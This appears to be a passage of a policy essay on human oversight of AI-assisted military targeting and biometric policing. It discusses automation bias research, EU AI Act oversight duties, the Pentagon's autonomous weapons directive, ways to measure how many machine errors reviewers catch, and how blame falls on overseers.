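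A command can be slow to stop an action even after someone has noticed the error. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet after mistaking it for a missile. No AI was to blame. The carrier group's legal officer noticed tracks that marked the supposed missile as friendly, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Experiments on hurried judgment usually measure how quickly one person notices an error. A crew also needs someone to turn that observation into an order, and the Navy could practise and time that step.

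A pause that comes too late for one target can still protect others. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson's commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule wouldn't have saved the school. But many records behind the first day's strikes were more than ten years old, so one disastrous error was evidence that the target list might contain others like it. A narrow version of the rule could suspend strikes on every fixed target whose record had the same warning, while still allowing urgent defence.

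### An experiment in nine countries

Some evidence on how people use AI advice in military decisions predates the war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, described as coming from a person or an AI system, and could change their answer.

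People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also changed when tasks were harder or the adviser was described as highly competent.

This matters for the Pentagon's plan to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff, many of whom will learn enough to use a chatbot confidently without learning where it fails. Veteran intelligence officers similarly complained to CNN that younger analysts who are used to these tools trust them too readily. However, Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public whose choices put no lives at risk, and the experiment compared people with different backgrounds. It can't show that a course which moves an officer along the curve would also change the officer's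 behaviour.

Expertise in the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Maven project, said targeting withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

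### Oversight under the EU AI Act

European law comes closer than most to naming the problem. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in policing, recruitment and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
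- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations using the systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these provisions cover much of what a challenger needs, including the power to stop. They cover time less fully, and Article 14 does not protect an overseer whose objection turns out to be mistaken.

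The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras to a police database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate, so some of the most serious uses may be exempt.

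The two-person rule gives each person a veto. Suppose each person, working alone, would wrongly confirm 30 of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 9, but if the second person follows the first, both would confirm all 30. The rule also blocks some correct matches, because two people who each independently confirm 90 of 100 true matches would both confirm only 81.

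Experiments suggest that whether a second reviewer helps depends on how the police arrange the work. Both officers will normally see the machine's proposed match, so neither forms a judgment without it. The Act requires the system's logs to identify who verified each match, which makes individual feedback possible. However, according to its preamble, logging the separate verifications may be enough to comply, so an organisation could meet the rule even if both officers approved each match with a quick click.

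None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not have covered targeting software like Maven even if it had been in force.

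### The American directive and the law of war

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a ship's defences may fire at incoming missiles by themselves while a person supervises.

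The directive calls for realistic testing, trained operators, displays they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use. But this approval process is for weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that recommends targets for people to approve, or a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report, although either can put the same error in front of a commander.

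The law of war applies whatever tools the commander uses. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on time. A crew with thirty seconds to stop a missile can check much less than a staff with weeks to prepare a list of buildings to strike, so it matters that the Minab strike was planned in advance.

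So the law already imposes a duty to stop, but a junior analyst with doubts may have no power to make the commander wait. An armed force could supply that power by giving named officers the right to suspend any planned strike, except in immediate self-defence, until somebody answers their objection in writing. Commanders would still make the final decision but could no longer dismiss an old warning without recording a reason that investigators could later read.

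### What the rules leave unmeasured

Neither Article 14 nor the directive sets a minimum share of machine errors that the human overseer must catch. An organisation could train its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and give people full authority to press it, and those people could still miss nine errors out of ten. The rules also set no minimum time per decision and do not require anyone to count objections and check how many were correct.

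In their letter, the senators ask for standards ensuring that no circulated intelligence product contains an AI-generated error. No check can guarantee that, and an organisation judged by such a standard would have a reason not to look for errors. It would be more useful to measure the share of errors that checks catch.

During an exercise, a military headquarters could plant false entries in a practice target list, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many reach the approved version. It could also time how long a junior officer's objection takes to produce a hold order. The test would need a fairly large number of planted errors. If staff caught all of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. Catching all of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

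Since Minab, Palantir has reportedly built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. These tools may prevent a repeat if they can read notes like the one from 2019, but if they read only the main database, they will share its errors. They could also strengthen people's expectation that the software will flag any problem, an expectation that reportedly did harm before the strike.

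### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame without having had control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the overseer similarly protects the system and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. Although they had the authority to act, they lacked the evidence to act correctly.

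The idea doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. If CNN's account of Minab is right, the senior commanders are responsible in the ordinary sense, because they had a warning and the power to wait, and chose not to. An analyst whose superiors allowed only a few days to update thousands of records would be much less responsible. So would a Central Command officer who wrongly believed that Maven checked the age of its data, if nobody had explained what the contract with Palantir covered. The analyst who sent out the report on the Chinese ship falls somewhere between these cases, because the analyst chose to use a chatbot but the service had no common rule for checking its answers.

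Making individuals accountable can therefore help or harm. In the monitoring experiments, people who expected personal feedback checked more carefully, but they could open the readings and had time to do so. When a police officer has only ten seconds to check each face match, recording the officer's name mostly determines who will be blamed for a mistake. To learn about errors without making people afraid to report them, American aviation lets pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A military version could similarly protect an officer who delays a strike in good faith and turns out to be wrong.
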